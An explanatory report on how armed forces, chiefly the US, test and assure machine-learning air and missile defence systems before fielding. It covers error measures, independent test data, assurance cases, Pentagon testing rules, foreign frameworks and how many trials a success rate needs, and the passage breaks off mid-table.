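# How militaries test AI-based defensive systems before deployment

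## What are AI-based defensive systems, and what does it mean to assure one?

An AI-based defensive system is a military system that uses machine learning to find, identify or stop an incoming attack. In machine learning, engineers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts itself until its answers fit them, so the engineers don't have to write out every decision in advance. Armed forces are putting such programs into guns and interceptors that shoot down drones, software that merges reports from many sensors, and ground stations that watch for missile launches. People may die if the system misses a missile or mistakes an airliner for one.

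An armed force tests a system before deployment to learn how often it makes each kind of mistake, and under what conditions. The goal is assurance: confidence, justified by evidence, that the system will do what its intended use requires.

### The engagement chain

Air defence crews follow a fixed sequence of steps. The U.S. Army's field manual for air and missile defence, *FM 3-01* (2020), lists them as surveil, detect, track/identify, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engage, and assess.

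Suppose a cruise missile is flying towards an airbase. A radar searching the sky makes a detection when it picks up an echo that stands out from the background. The software uses the positions from further echoes to build a track with a speed and a heading. The next step is identification, the judgement of whether the object is friendly or hostile. In the manual, identification includes two narrower tasks. Classification establishes what the object is (here, a cruise missile), and discrimination separates real objects of interest from decoys and other distractions. Threat evaluation then works out what the missile is heading for, where it will strike and when. When several threats are in the air at once, the defenders can use those answers to rank them. Weapons assignment pairs each threat with a launcher or missile and, where the weapon needs guidance from the ground, with a radar. The engagement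 runs from launch to impact, after which the crew assesses the result and decides whether to shoot again.

Errors pass down this chain. If the classifier labels the missile a bird, nobody evaluates it as a threat or assigns a weapon to it, however well the later steps work.

A learned component can take over one link, such as classification, or several in a row, as in interceptor drones now used in Ukraine. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that a new technology automates 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the drone to destroying a Shahed-type attack drone, and that it has worked in combat in the Kharkiv region. The 95% measures how much of the cycle is automated, and the ministry gives no success rate. MaXon Systems developed the system, which draws on the country's radar network, according to *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing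 Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*, from the government-run outlet UNITED24 Media. An operator watches the tracks, selects a target and gives the order to engage. The interceptor then flies to the target, identifies it, tracks it and attacks it on its own. Identification happens twice, first when a person picks a track on a screen and again when software on the drone classifies the object ahead as the enemy.

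Sensor fusion means combining reports from several sensors into one picture of what is where. The hard part is deciding which reports belong together. Two radars and a satellite may each report an object, and the software has to determine whether there is one missile or three. If it merges two missiles into one, the defenders lose track of a real threat. If it splits one into two, they may fire at nothing. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, describes a current attempt to use machine learning for this job. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a tool that fuses live video, satellite imagery, radar data and classified intelligence reports into alerts, each with a confidence score. The office says existing tools struggle to tell closely spaced objects apart. No such system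 is in the field yet. The office set numerical targets for speed but not for accuracy. It wants results within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two, but asks only for "significant" improvement in accuracy over existing systems.

Missile early warning starts in orbit, where infrared satellites look for the heat of a rocket launch. The US Space Force is replacing the ground software that processes their data with a system named FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution). According to Sodders in *Sense, Make Sense, Win*, FORGE already handles data from two older families of warning satellites, and the Space Force plans to add ground radars so that operators can match satellite sightings to radar tracks. Space Operations Command, the Space Force command that runs the warning squadrons, confirms that the 11th Space Warning Squadron accepted FORGE's second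 delivery for operational use on 23 September 2025. The developer, SciTec (2025), advertises "AI/ML throughout the stack" and says it makes the system more sensitive, so that it detects stealthier threats sooner. SciTec gives no numbers to support this claim. Numbers would matter because a more sensitive detector tends to pick up more harmless events as well as more missiles.

### Written rules and learned behaviour

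Much defensive software follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. A simple rule might classify an object as a cruise missile if it flies faster than 200 metres per second, stays below 300 metres, and sends no friendly identification signal. A reviewer can ask who chose 300 metres, and a tester can try 299 and 301. Real programs contain thousands of rules, and nobody tests every combination, but when the software gets a case wrong, an engineer can usually find the line that caused the error and change it.

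A learned classifier has no such line. It is typically a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there may be millions. Training starts from arbitrary weights. The training program takes a labelled example, such as a recorded radar track that a person has marked "missile" or "not missile", computes the network's answer, compares it with the label, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples. The code for all this is short and readable to anyone with the right background, but nearly the same code would sort photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. Everything specific to missiles is in the weights, and in general no single weight stands for speed, altitude or anything else a reviewer could check.

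This makes verification harder. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that small changes in the input may produce chaotic changes in the output, and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee behaviour. Testers can neither try all conditions nor easily reason about correctness, according to the paper, which comes from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A tester who sees the hand-written rule work at 290 and 299 metres knows what it will do at 295, but can only make a reasonable guess about a network.

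The evidence therefore has to come from running the model on data, and it can be no better than the data. *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter in a study of Air Force AI testing by the National Academies, a US scientific advisory body, sets two standards for a dataset. It should be sound, meaning that every sample is a legitimate example of an input the system could receive, and complete, meaning that the samples cover all such inputs. Completeness is much harder to achieve, because rare events leave few recordings and events that have not happened yet can only be simulated. Missile defence has both problems, since attacks are rare and there are no recordings of missiles that an enemy has not yet flown.

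Developers divide their data into three parts. They train the network on the training data, use the validation data to compare versions of the network and choose settings, and hold back the test data for a final score. They keep the parts separate because a large network can memorise its training examples, and because when developers pick a version for its high validation score, part of that score is probably due to luck. The strictest safeguard is an independent test dataset that the developer never sees. Two public image-recognition contests, PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, came close to this. According to the National Academies, the organisers withheld the correct labels for the test images and scored the entries on their own server.

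Keeping the files separate is not enough. If one missile flight yields fifty short tracks and a developer splits them at random across the three parts, the test will include tracks from a flight the network was trained on.

### Accuracy, recall and precision

Suppose testers run a missile classifier on 10,000 radar tracks. Of these, 200 are missiles and 9,800 are harmless things such as airliners, birds and weather. The system raises an alarm on 180 of the missiles and misses 20. It also raises 98 false alarms.

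| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not a missile | 98 | 9,702 | 9,800 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of real threats that the system detects (180 out of 200, or 90%). Precision is the share of its alarms that are real threats (180 out of 278, or about 65%). Accuracy is the share of all tracks that it classifies correctly, whether they are threats or not (9,882 out of 10,000, or 98.8%).

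Accuracy is the least useful measure of a detector's performance, although it sounds the most impressive. A system that never raised an alarm would miss every missile but still score 98%, because it would classify all 9,800 harmless tracks correctly. The accuracy of a detector that catches nine missiles in ten differs from that by less than one percentage point.

Recall alone can also mislead. A system that raises an alarm for every track has a recall of 100% and a precision of 2%. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, the system would catch some of the 20 missiles it missed but raise more false alarms. Any report of recall should therefore include the precision at the same threshold.

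Precision also depends on how common missiles are, which the enemy controls. In a quiet week, the same software might process 10,000 tracks, of which only 20 are missiles. If it still catches 90% of missiles and still raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless tracks, it produces 18 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so its precision falls from 65% to about 15%. Test sets often need many missiles so that recall isn't measured on only a few cases. As a result, the precision that testers measure may be far higher than what a crew gets on an ordinary night.

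### How much a person decides

The harm a false alarm does depends on how much of the engagement a person controls. Military writing distinguishes three degrees of control. With a human in the loop, the system proposes an engagement and waits for approval. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes once the system is running. Peck reports that the Pentagon, in its sensor-fusion request, asks for software that can support all three. The U.S. Army manual defines the "kill chain" as the linked series of commanders who can authorise an engagement.

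These degrees describe single steps better than whole systems. The Ukrainian interceptor has a human in the loop for the decision to attack but, according to the ministry, not for the final identification. Another Ukrainian weapon, the Sky Sentinel turret, automates more steps. It combines a heavy machine gun with commercial sensors and AI software, costs $150,000, and has a short range and trouble with bad weather, according to the U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026). Once a crew has positioned the turret and connected it to radar data, it detects and tracks targets, calculates the shot and fires on its own, UNITED24 Media reports. The human is on the loop if a soldier is watching and can stop the turret, and out of the loop otherwise.

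In the 10,000-track example, a crew in the loop could examine the 98 false alarms and reject many of them, but this would take time, which is short when a missile is minutes away. A turret that fires on every alarm would shoot at 98 harmless objects. Human approval would not help with the 20 missed missiles if the crew relies on the software to detect them, because they would never appear on the screen. Testers therefore need to know whether a person or the system itself will act on the output before they can judge which error rate is tolerable.

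### Developmental and operational testing

Armed forces have long tested equipment in two stages. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testing has real users operate the system under realistic conditions, to judge whether it works for its mission. For the missile classifier, a developmental test might use recorded tracks to check whether it reaches the 90% recall required by the contract. An operational test might seat an ordinary crew at the consoles during an exercise, with target drones in the air and the radios failing, and count how many drones the crew stops in time. A classifier can pass the first test and fail the second, for instance because the crew has stopped believing its alarms.

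The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the strict sequence of tests the US Department of the Air Force has traditionally used. An aircraft that fails developmental testing returns to the engineers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it goes back a stage. Once it passes both, the service clears it for use. The report concludes that this sequence has worked well for seventy years but does not work for AI.

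The committee's reason is that a learned system is never finished. It considers it certain that deployed models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. The usual fix is to retrain the model on those cases, but testers must then evaluate the new model. A system that passes its operational test in spring may be running different weights by autumn. AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with tools and memory, are even harder to test in two successive stages. Both kinds of test are still necessary, because official rules require evidence before fielding and the two stages test different things, but the second must now begin before the first ends.

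### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written argument that a system is fit for use. It contains claims about the system, the evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. This reasoning is needed because test results alone do not establish whether a system is fit for use. Kapusta and colleagues begin every case with the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to check against evidence.

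The link between evidence and claim is easy to neglect because it looks obvious in a good case. Suppose a developer claims of the missile classifier, "The system will detect at least 90% of the missiles fired at this coastal base." The evidence is the test above, in which the classifier detected 180 of 200 missiles. The test was conducted honestly, the data were independent, and the arithmetic is correct.

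Of the 200 missiles in the test, 170 flew high and 30 skimmed the sea, where radar echoes from the waves make them hard to pick out. The system caught 168 of the high flyers and 12 of the sea-skimmers, for a total of 180. But the enemy near this base uses sea-skimmers for nine shots in ten. At 40% recall on those and almost 99% on the rest, the system would catch about 46% of incoming missiles. The claim is badly wrong, even though all the evidence for it is true, because it relies on an unstated assumption that the missiles in the test resembled the missiles in the attack.

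Once that step is written down, a reviewer can challenge it. An honest developer can then either improve the system against sea-skimmers and test it on many more of them, or limit the claim to high-flying missiles. Limiting the claim means admitting that the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the system has been shown to work, is smaller than the base needs. The "defined scope" in the top-level claim deserves suspicion because a developer can define a scope wider than the envelope the tests support.

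An assurance argument can also miss a danger that falls outside what each reviewer checks. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two separate inspections. Security testers look for the usual software weaknesses but do not check whether a subtly altered input could cause the model to make an error. A safety board confirms that the mechanical parts are reliable but does not consider that such an error could cause a dangerous movement. Both findings are correct, but neither covers the danger. Kapusta and colleagues propose combining safety, security, legal and performance evidence in one argument, where reviewers are more likely to notice a missing link.

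Their framework, however, lets each programme decide how much recall is enough and how much risk is acceptable. It defines a system as "assured" once the relevant stakeholders have sufficient confidence in the top-level claim and have accepted the case for it. The classifier would have met that definition if the commander of the coastal base had signed on the basis of 180 out of 200.

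## What must a system show before it may be fielded?

The two main US rules specify what evidence a programme needs and who must gather and judge it. They don't set a minimum recall or precision for a defensive system, and each programme writes its own pass marks into its requirements.

The more detailed rule is the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). It governs operational testing and live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how well its weapons destroy their targets. The department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), adds requirements for weapons that act with some independence from their operators.

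The manual applies to all procurement routes and names missile defence as an example of a non-standard programme that must comply. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, because test procedures are most mature there. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which produces text or images, until test procedures for them mature. That exclusion could matter for sensor fusion. If a company answered the Defense Innovation Unit's request with a package containing a radar classifier and a language model that reads intelligence reports, the manual would cover the classifier but not the language model.

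The manual was still in force, unamended, in July 2026. The official list of manuals, *DoW Issuances*, published by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), includes changes made as late as 10 July and shows 5000.101 with its original date and no change number. The manual implements a general instruction on operational testing, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, whose latest entry is from April 2026, shows no replacement for that instruction.

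### Four kinds of dataset

The Department of Defense manual adds a fourth dataset to the usual three.

| Dataset | Purpose | Does the developer see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach the model | Yes |
| Validation | Compare versions and choose settings | Yes |
| Test | Measure what the finished model can do | Yes |
| Independent test | Judge performance in operations | No |

Developers and testers share the ordinary test dataset so that both evaluate the model in the same way. But a developer can then look at the cases and favour the version that does best on them, and only the independent dataset guards against this.

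The independent dataset may contain real recordings, synthetic ones or both, but no example from the other three datasets. It must represent operations and use existing scenarios, such as those the Pentagon uses in defence planning. It must also cover familiar cases, add new ones from outside the range of the training data, and allow for spurious or erroneous inputs. To represent operations at the coastal base, where nine in ten enemy missiles are sea-skimmers, testers would have filled the dataset mostly with sea-skimmers, and the classifier would have scored about 46% instead of 90%.

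The ban on shared examples would still allow different tracks from one missile flight to appear in both the training data and the independent dataset. Testers who want the datasets to be independent have to keep all tracks from a flight in the same dataset, a requirement that isn't explicit in the manual.

The programme manager, who runs the project for the government, must work with the test organisations to appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test datasets. The service's operational test agency, which is separate from the developer, must hold data back for its own tests. One passage requires testers to share "test datasets" with developers, while another requires them to withhold "the test datasets". These requirements are consistent only if the second passage means the independent datasets.

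### The model alone, then the whole system

Testers can examine a model on its own before anyone connects it to a radar or a gun. Under the manual, they account for randomness in training, since training twice on the same data may produce two different models. A test score therefore applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Testers can also track how the model's performance varies during training, including its performance under attack.

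The test organisations then test the model inside the system that will use it, which can expose faults that were absent in the laboratory. For example, a developer may have to compress a network, perhaps by rounding its weights, to fit it on the small computer in a gun turret. A missile track that scored just above the alarm threshold on the developer's machine may then score just below it on the turret. The test organisations must evaluate any effects of compression, how the model interacts with other components and with the crew, how it behaves in operational test cases, and what consequences its errors have. They must also assess how far people can understand the model's decisions (its interpretability) and whether users notice and react when the system does something unexpected.

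The manual lists what tests of the integrated system "must include", while tests of the model alone have only a list of what they "may include". This emphasis makes sense for a fielding decision, because a commander needs to know whether the battery stops missiles. But if a programme did little testing of the model alone and a missile got through, the testers would have trouble telling whether the radar, the classifier or the crew was at fault.

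### Data cards, model cards and test adequacy

Before testing, each programme writes a test strategy. The Department of Defense manual requires the strategy to include data cards and model cards. A data card records where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card sets out a model's intended uses, its limitations and its results under various relevant conditions. The strategy must also include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, and explain how the programme will adapt other measures to its mission.

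An accurate data card for the coastal base's classifier would have shown how few sea-skimmers the test contained, and the model card would have shown how many of them the classifier missed. Anyone who read both cards and knew which weapons the local enemy used would have seen the problem before signing off on the system.

Testers can rely on cards written by the developer only as far as they can check them. The programme manager must therefore ensure that testers have access to the training data, the trained models and their technical specifications, and the legal rights to use them. In practice, the government has to secure this access and these rights in the contract. Under the manual, test organisations help the programme manager with those terms.

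Test organisations must also define in advance what counts as enough testing. The manual suggests two kinds of measure. One compares the test data with the training data, since testing on near-copies of the training data would reveal little about how the system handles new cases. The other checks whether the test data include the combinations of conditions found where the system will operate.

Testers can easily miss combinations of conditions. Suppose they sort missile recordings by altitude (low, medium or high), sea state (calm, moderate or rough) and jamming (none, light or heavy), which gives 27 combinations. A set of 200 recordings can include every altitude, sea state and level of jamming but no low-flying missile over a rough sea under heavy jamming, which may be how a competent enemy would attack. The manual sets no minimum for either measure, so a programme can define adequacy loosely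 and still comply.

### Attacks on the model, and monitoring after fielding

The manual extends live fire testing, normally associated with shells and armour, to attacks on the AI. Testers must include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the data so that the model fails in a way that helps the attacker, and evasion, in which an attacker alters what the finished model sees. They must also include interrogation, which means querying a system to learn about it, and extraction. Security researchers generally use "extraction" to mean stealing a model or the data behind it. The manual's glossary instead defines it as retrieving information from data with AI techniques, which would cover much ordinary analysis.

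These tests are required, but the manual doesn't specify how capable the simulated attacker should be or how much recall a system may lose before it fails. A team that tried only one weak attack could claim to have met the requirement as written.

The duties continue after fielding. The programme manager must write down the criteria that will trigger new tests, and the test strategy must include a plan for spotting changes in the design or the environment that call for retesting. Test organisations must support automatic alerts, ways to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version if performance goes wrong. They must also make it possible to detect data drift in time. Data drift is distribution shift that develops during use, for instance when an enemy changes from high-flying missiles to sea-skimmers. The programme chooses the triggers, and a badly chosen one will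 miss problems. For example, a monitor that counts only alarms would not react to missiles the classifier never reported.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. US rules don't apply to the two Ukrainian weapons in the previous section, but the weapons illustrate the distinction. The Sky Sentinel turret would count as autonomous even with a soldier standing by to stop it. The interceptor drone would probably count as semi-autonomous, because an operator selects the track. The directive doesn't cover missile-warning software such as FORGE, because it is not a weapon, but Manual 5000.101 applies to such software if it uses supervised learning.

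The Department of Defense directive requires realistic developmental and operational testing for every weapon within its scope, whatever the procurement route. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and confirm that the service can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. If a later change creates a new operating state, the weapon may need more testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* gives machine learning as one possible cause of such a change. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon official who oversees this stage of testing, decides the scale of the retest.

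Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that the service can correct unintended behaviour fast enough, and that someone will monitor the weapon in use.

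Most systems of the kind described here can avoid the senior review, but they must still complete all the testing. The directive exempts autonomous weapons that defend an occupied base, or a vehicle or ship with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if the weapons fire at equipment rather than people and an operator supervises them and can stop them. A turret like Sky Sentinel, used against drones at a US base, would qualify while a soldier was supervising it. It would need the three approvals if it ran with nobody able to intervene.

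The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in urgent cases. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this as a loophole and cited a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

The directive also defines "minimising failure". The services and agencies that design a weapon must reduce the risk of unintended engagements to an acceptable level while meeting the mission's objectives. The definition explicitly excludes achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A programme therefore can't comply by raising the alarm threshold until false alarms disappear if doing so lets missiles through.

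This directive is due to change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum that directs agencies to adopt AI faster, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. The memorandum also orders the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In Congress, Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of it into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement, set criteria for testing, and create a central record of failures and near misses. The House version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. Liang was uncertain whether the Senate text would pass.

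### What binds and what advises

Directives and manuals bind the US armed forces, although manuals use "should" and "may" as well as "must", and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions for programmes that office oversees. Guidebooks are only advisory. To avoid costly rework, the Department of Defense's guidebook on developmental testing, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), recommends testing early how people work with the system, how well their trust matches its reliability, and whether it behaves in unplanned ways. A second guidebook, from January 2025, covers developmental testing of software in general.

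Directive 3000.09 requires developmental testing for weapons, but the guidebook leaves the method for testing the AI optional. A binding manual, the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), prescribes procedures for security testing at the same stage, but the official list of manuals contains no equivalent for AI. The AI rules are therefore weakest for the earliest tests, when a fault in the training data is cheapest to fix.

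Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether a programme office could work from the rules of the Software Acquisition Pathway as written. This pathway is the procurement route for programmes that consist mainly of software. They invented two programmes and followed the planning documents each would have to produce. One was an AI that fuses imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, with components similar to those of defensive sensor fusion. The other was a conventional flight planner. For each programme they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support on five concerns.

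Testing was the only concern on which the AI programme received explicit support. Even there, the core rules did not cover how to set pass marks for a system whose behaviour varies by chance, or how to map its operating envelope. The Pentagon's AI office covered both in supplementary guidance. A programme office that missed that guidance could end up testing a learned model like conventional software, with a fixed right answer for every input.

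The rules gave partial support on data, security and traceability, upkeep after fielding, and human oversight. They required offices to protect training data but not to set standards for labelling it. They required monitoring but did not define how much performance loss should trigger retraining. They also did not require a record linking each released model to the exact data and settings that produced it, so after a failure investigators might be unable to tell poisoned data from a software bug. The flight planner had few of these problems.

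One analyst did all the coding, and both programmes were imaginary, so the ratings are expert judgements about documents rather than observations of real projects. Lugo and Davis list the documents they analysed, as they stood in November 2025, but the list omits Manual 5000.101, which had then been in force for eleven months and also applies to the software pathway. Including it would have made the support for testing look stronger, and its data cards and retesting criteria might have raised some of the partial ratings. The complaint about retraining would largely still apply, because the manual also leaves the trigger to the programme.

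### Pressure for faster approval

In autumn 2026, the Pentagon gave officials more reason to approve counter-drone weapons quickly. Under a memorandum published on 2 October, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, according to *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026). They must use relevant test data and earlier approvals to speed up comparable decisions, and grant interim or conditional approval when testing shows that the risk is low or manageable. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester notifies the Secretary's office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work.

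The policy still relies on tests, but it makes refusal harder for the official than approval. There is a reasonable case for this, since a base without a working defence is also at risk. The word "comparable" creates a danger for learned systems, because a classifier's good results at a desert base are little evidence of how it will perform in a harbour full of gulls. The memorandum also stops the services from repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. The safety of this rule depends on whether officials treat retraining the model as a material change when the gun itself stays the same.

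### Rules outside the United States

Public documents from other governments deal mostly with principles and management, and much less with test procedure. The closest British counterpart to the US manual is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, whose first part the Ministry of Defence published as a directive in November 2024. It is broader, covering governance, development and assurance over a system's whole life, and it makes senior officers answerable for responsible AI within their organisations. However, it doesn't set out a test sequence as detailed as the American one.

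India launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence, with guidelines for the armed forces, in October 2024. It is organised around reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. Robustness and security overlap with the US tests against attack, while privacy has no direct counterpart among the US military's five ethical principles for AI.

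NATO members agreed on six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including reliability and governability, and the alliance's revised 2024 strategy calls for a shared network for testing AI. Each member still buys and approves its own weapons. The European Defence Agency's 2025 white paper on trustworthy AI in defence is advisory. The European Union's AI Act is binding but exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

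China's 2021 position paper on military AI, submitted to United Nations talks on conventional weapons, calls for safe and reliable technology and for weapons that stay under human control, but it contains no test procedure. In 2022, Chinese state media announced new regulations on testing military equipment but did not publish the full text, so outsiders can't tell whether Chinese testers keep an independent dataset or what score they require.

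| Rules | Who tests | Who decides | What is mandatory | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Manual 5000.101 | Operational test agencies and live fire testers | The programme's decision authority | Independent data, whole-system tests, attacks on the AI, monitoring | Full text |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The service or agency that owns the weapon | Three senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt or has a waiver | Developmental and operational tests, legal review | Full text |
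| US 2025 AI guidebook | Developmental testers | No separate approval | Nothing by itself | Full text |
| UK JSP 936 | The organisation responsible for the system | Defence authorities, with named senior officers for AI | The directive's requirements on governance and assurance | First part |
| India's framework | The armed forces and developers | Indian defence authorities | Guidelines, with no public pass mark | Principles and official summaries |
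| NATO | Member states | Member states | Agreed principles, with no common fielding test | Strategy summaries |
| European Defence Agency | Member states | Member states | Nothing by itself | White paper |
| China | Military test bodies | Military authorities | Unknown for AI | Position paper and news summaries |

### Legal review

A new weapon also has to pass a legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United Kingdom and China are parties, while the United States and India are not, but US policy imposes a similar duty. The Department of Defense directive requires military lawyers to check each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon against domestic and international law, in particular the law of war. Where the senior review applies,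 they complete a preliminary legal review before formal development and a final one before fielding. Vincent reports that, under the November memorandum, completed reviews of counter-drone weapons go to the Pentagon's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

To judge whether an air defence weapon can tell an attacking drone from a civilian aircraft, the lawyers need the testers to provide its false alarm rate in the airspace where the crew will use it. The testers can't provide that rate if their tests included no civilian traffic.

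## How many trials are enough, and what can simulation add?

A mediocre system can pass a short series of tests by luck. Testers therefore have to work out how many trials would make luck an unlikely explanation before they give a success rate to the commanders and lawyers who rely on it.

### Counting failure-free trials

If an interceptor hits its target 90% of the time, the chance of two hits in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the chance of 29 in a row is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. For a worse interceptor, the chance is even smaller. Testers who see 29 hits in 29 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the hit rate is above 90%. The 95% describes the test, which an interceptor with a hit rate of 90% or less would pass less than one time in twenty.

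The same reasoning works for any required success rate p. Testers need enough trials for pⁿ to fall to 0.05, and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Testers round the answer up.

| Success rate to show | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Testers can estimate the number of trials they need by dividing three by the failure rate they want to rule out, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes about 300 trials.

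The formula assumes no failures. If the interceptor misses once, testers need 46 trials instead of 29 to support the 90% claim. Even a good system is likely to fail the 29-trial test, since an interceptor that hits 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of 29 hits in a row. To have a fair chance of passing, a programme has to build an interceptor much better than the requirement or plan for more trials.

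### The record of live intercept tests

Live tests against ballistic missiles are slow and need a target missile, an interceptor and a large stretch of empty sea. The table covers three US programmes: THAAD, a mobile system that hits missiles near the end of their flight; Aegis, which fires from ships and some sites on land; and Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD), which protects the United States against long-range missiles. The hits and misses come from the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record*. The table leaves out tests in which the target failed. The last column applies the same 95% standard.

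| Programme | Hits | Misses | Success rate shown at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD | 16 | 0 | At least 83% |
| Aegis | 42 | 10 | At least 70% |
| GMD | 12 | 8 | At least 39% |

The tally has small errors. Its total for one Aegis interceptor does not match its list of tests, and it omits a successful intercept at Guam in December 2024. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 assessment by the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), includes that test. Correcting the errors would not bring any programme to 90%.

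The Missile Defense Agency, which develops all three systems, correctly describes THAAD's intercept record as perfect, but THAAD would need 13 more hits without a miss to show a success rate of 90%, and 283 more to show 99%. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance counts 107 attempts since 2001 to destroy a missile by direct collision, across these programmes and the Patriot PAC-3 interceptor. That is about a third of the 299 trials that a single system would need to show 99%.

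Even fewer trials are useful for testing a component that identifies targets. In three of GMD's eight failures, the kill vehicle (the part that steers into the warhead) did not separate from its booster, and in two others the interceptor never launched. Those five tests gave no evidence about whether the kill vehicle could pick out a warhead. GMD's four most recent tests, between 2014 and 2023, all succeeded. Even if a programme counted only these tests because the older interceptors were different machines, four hits in four tests would show, with 95% confidence, only that the success rate is at least 47%.

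More flights are hard to arrange. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that only 37% of missile defence flight tests over a decade took place on schedule, according to Defense Daily's *GAO* (2020). In December 2024, DOT&E rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan because it lacked the resources for future flights. The agency has since received full funding to replace one of the ships that collect test data and partial funding to replace a second, but it does not expect both replacements to be fully operational before fiscal year 2031.

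### What a run of successes covers

The formula assumes that trials are independent and drawn from the conditions in which the system will be used. Twenty-nine hits on single, high-flying missiles therefore don't support a claim about sea-skimmers, or about twenty missiles arriving together. DOT&E reports that the Missile Defense Agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a particular new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. DOT&E accordingly concludes only that GMD has shown it can defend against a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures.

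Testers can run a classifier on its own far more cheaply than they can fly an interceptor, so a test with 2,995 recordings may be feasible. But tracks from the same flight are so alike that 3,000 tracks from 60 missile flights may provide little more evidence than 60 independent trials. Running one recording through a fixed network a thousand times usually adds nothing, because the network produces the same output each time.

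A run of successes is also direct evidence only about the version of the system that was tested. The Missile Defense Agency keeps changing the software of THAAD's radar and fire control in response to real attacks, and DOT&E wants those updates to undergo operational testing. If a developer retrains a classifier every month, testers need new trials each month or a good argument that the old results still apply.

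### Getting more from few trials

In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once, following a plan that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Suppose they want to know how altitude, sea state, jamming, missile size and the number of missiles affect the range at which a radar detects an attack. With two settings for each condition, there are 32 combinations. Testers can fly 16 of them, chosen so that each setting occurs in eight flights. Comparing the eight low flights with the eight high ones shows the effect of altitude, and the same 16 flights can be compared in this way for each of the other four conditions. If the combinations are well chosen, testers can also estimate how each pair of conditions interacts.

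The plan works only if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. If the radar has trouble only with low missiles over a rough sea under jamming, analysts may attribute the loss of range to something else. Designed experiments also work best with measurements such as detection range or miss distance, since a hit-or-miss result carries much less information.

Combinatorial testing is a way to look for failures. The earlier example of three altitudes, three sea states and three levels of jamming had 27 combinations. Nine trials are enough to include every pair of settings:

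| Altitude | Calm sea | Moderate sea | Rough sea |
|---|---|---|---|
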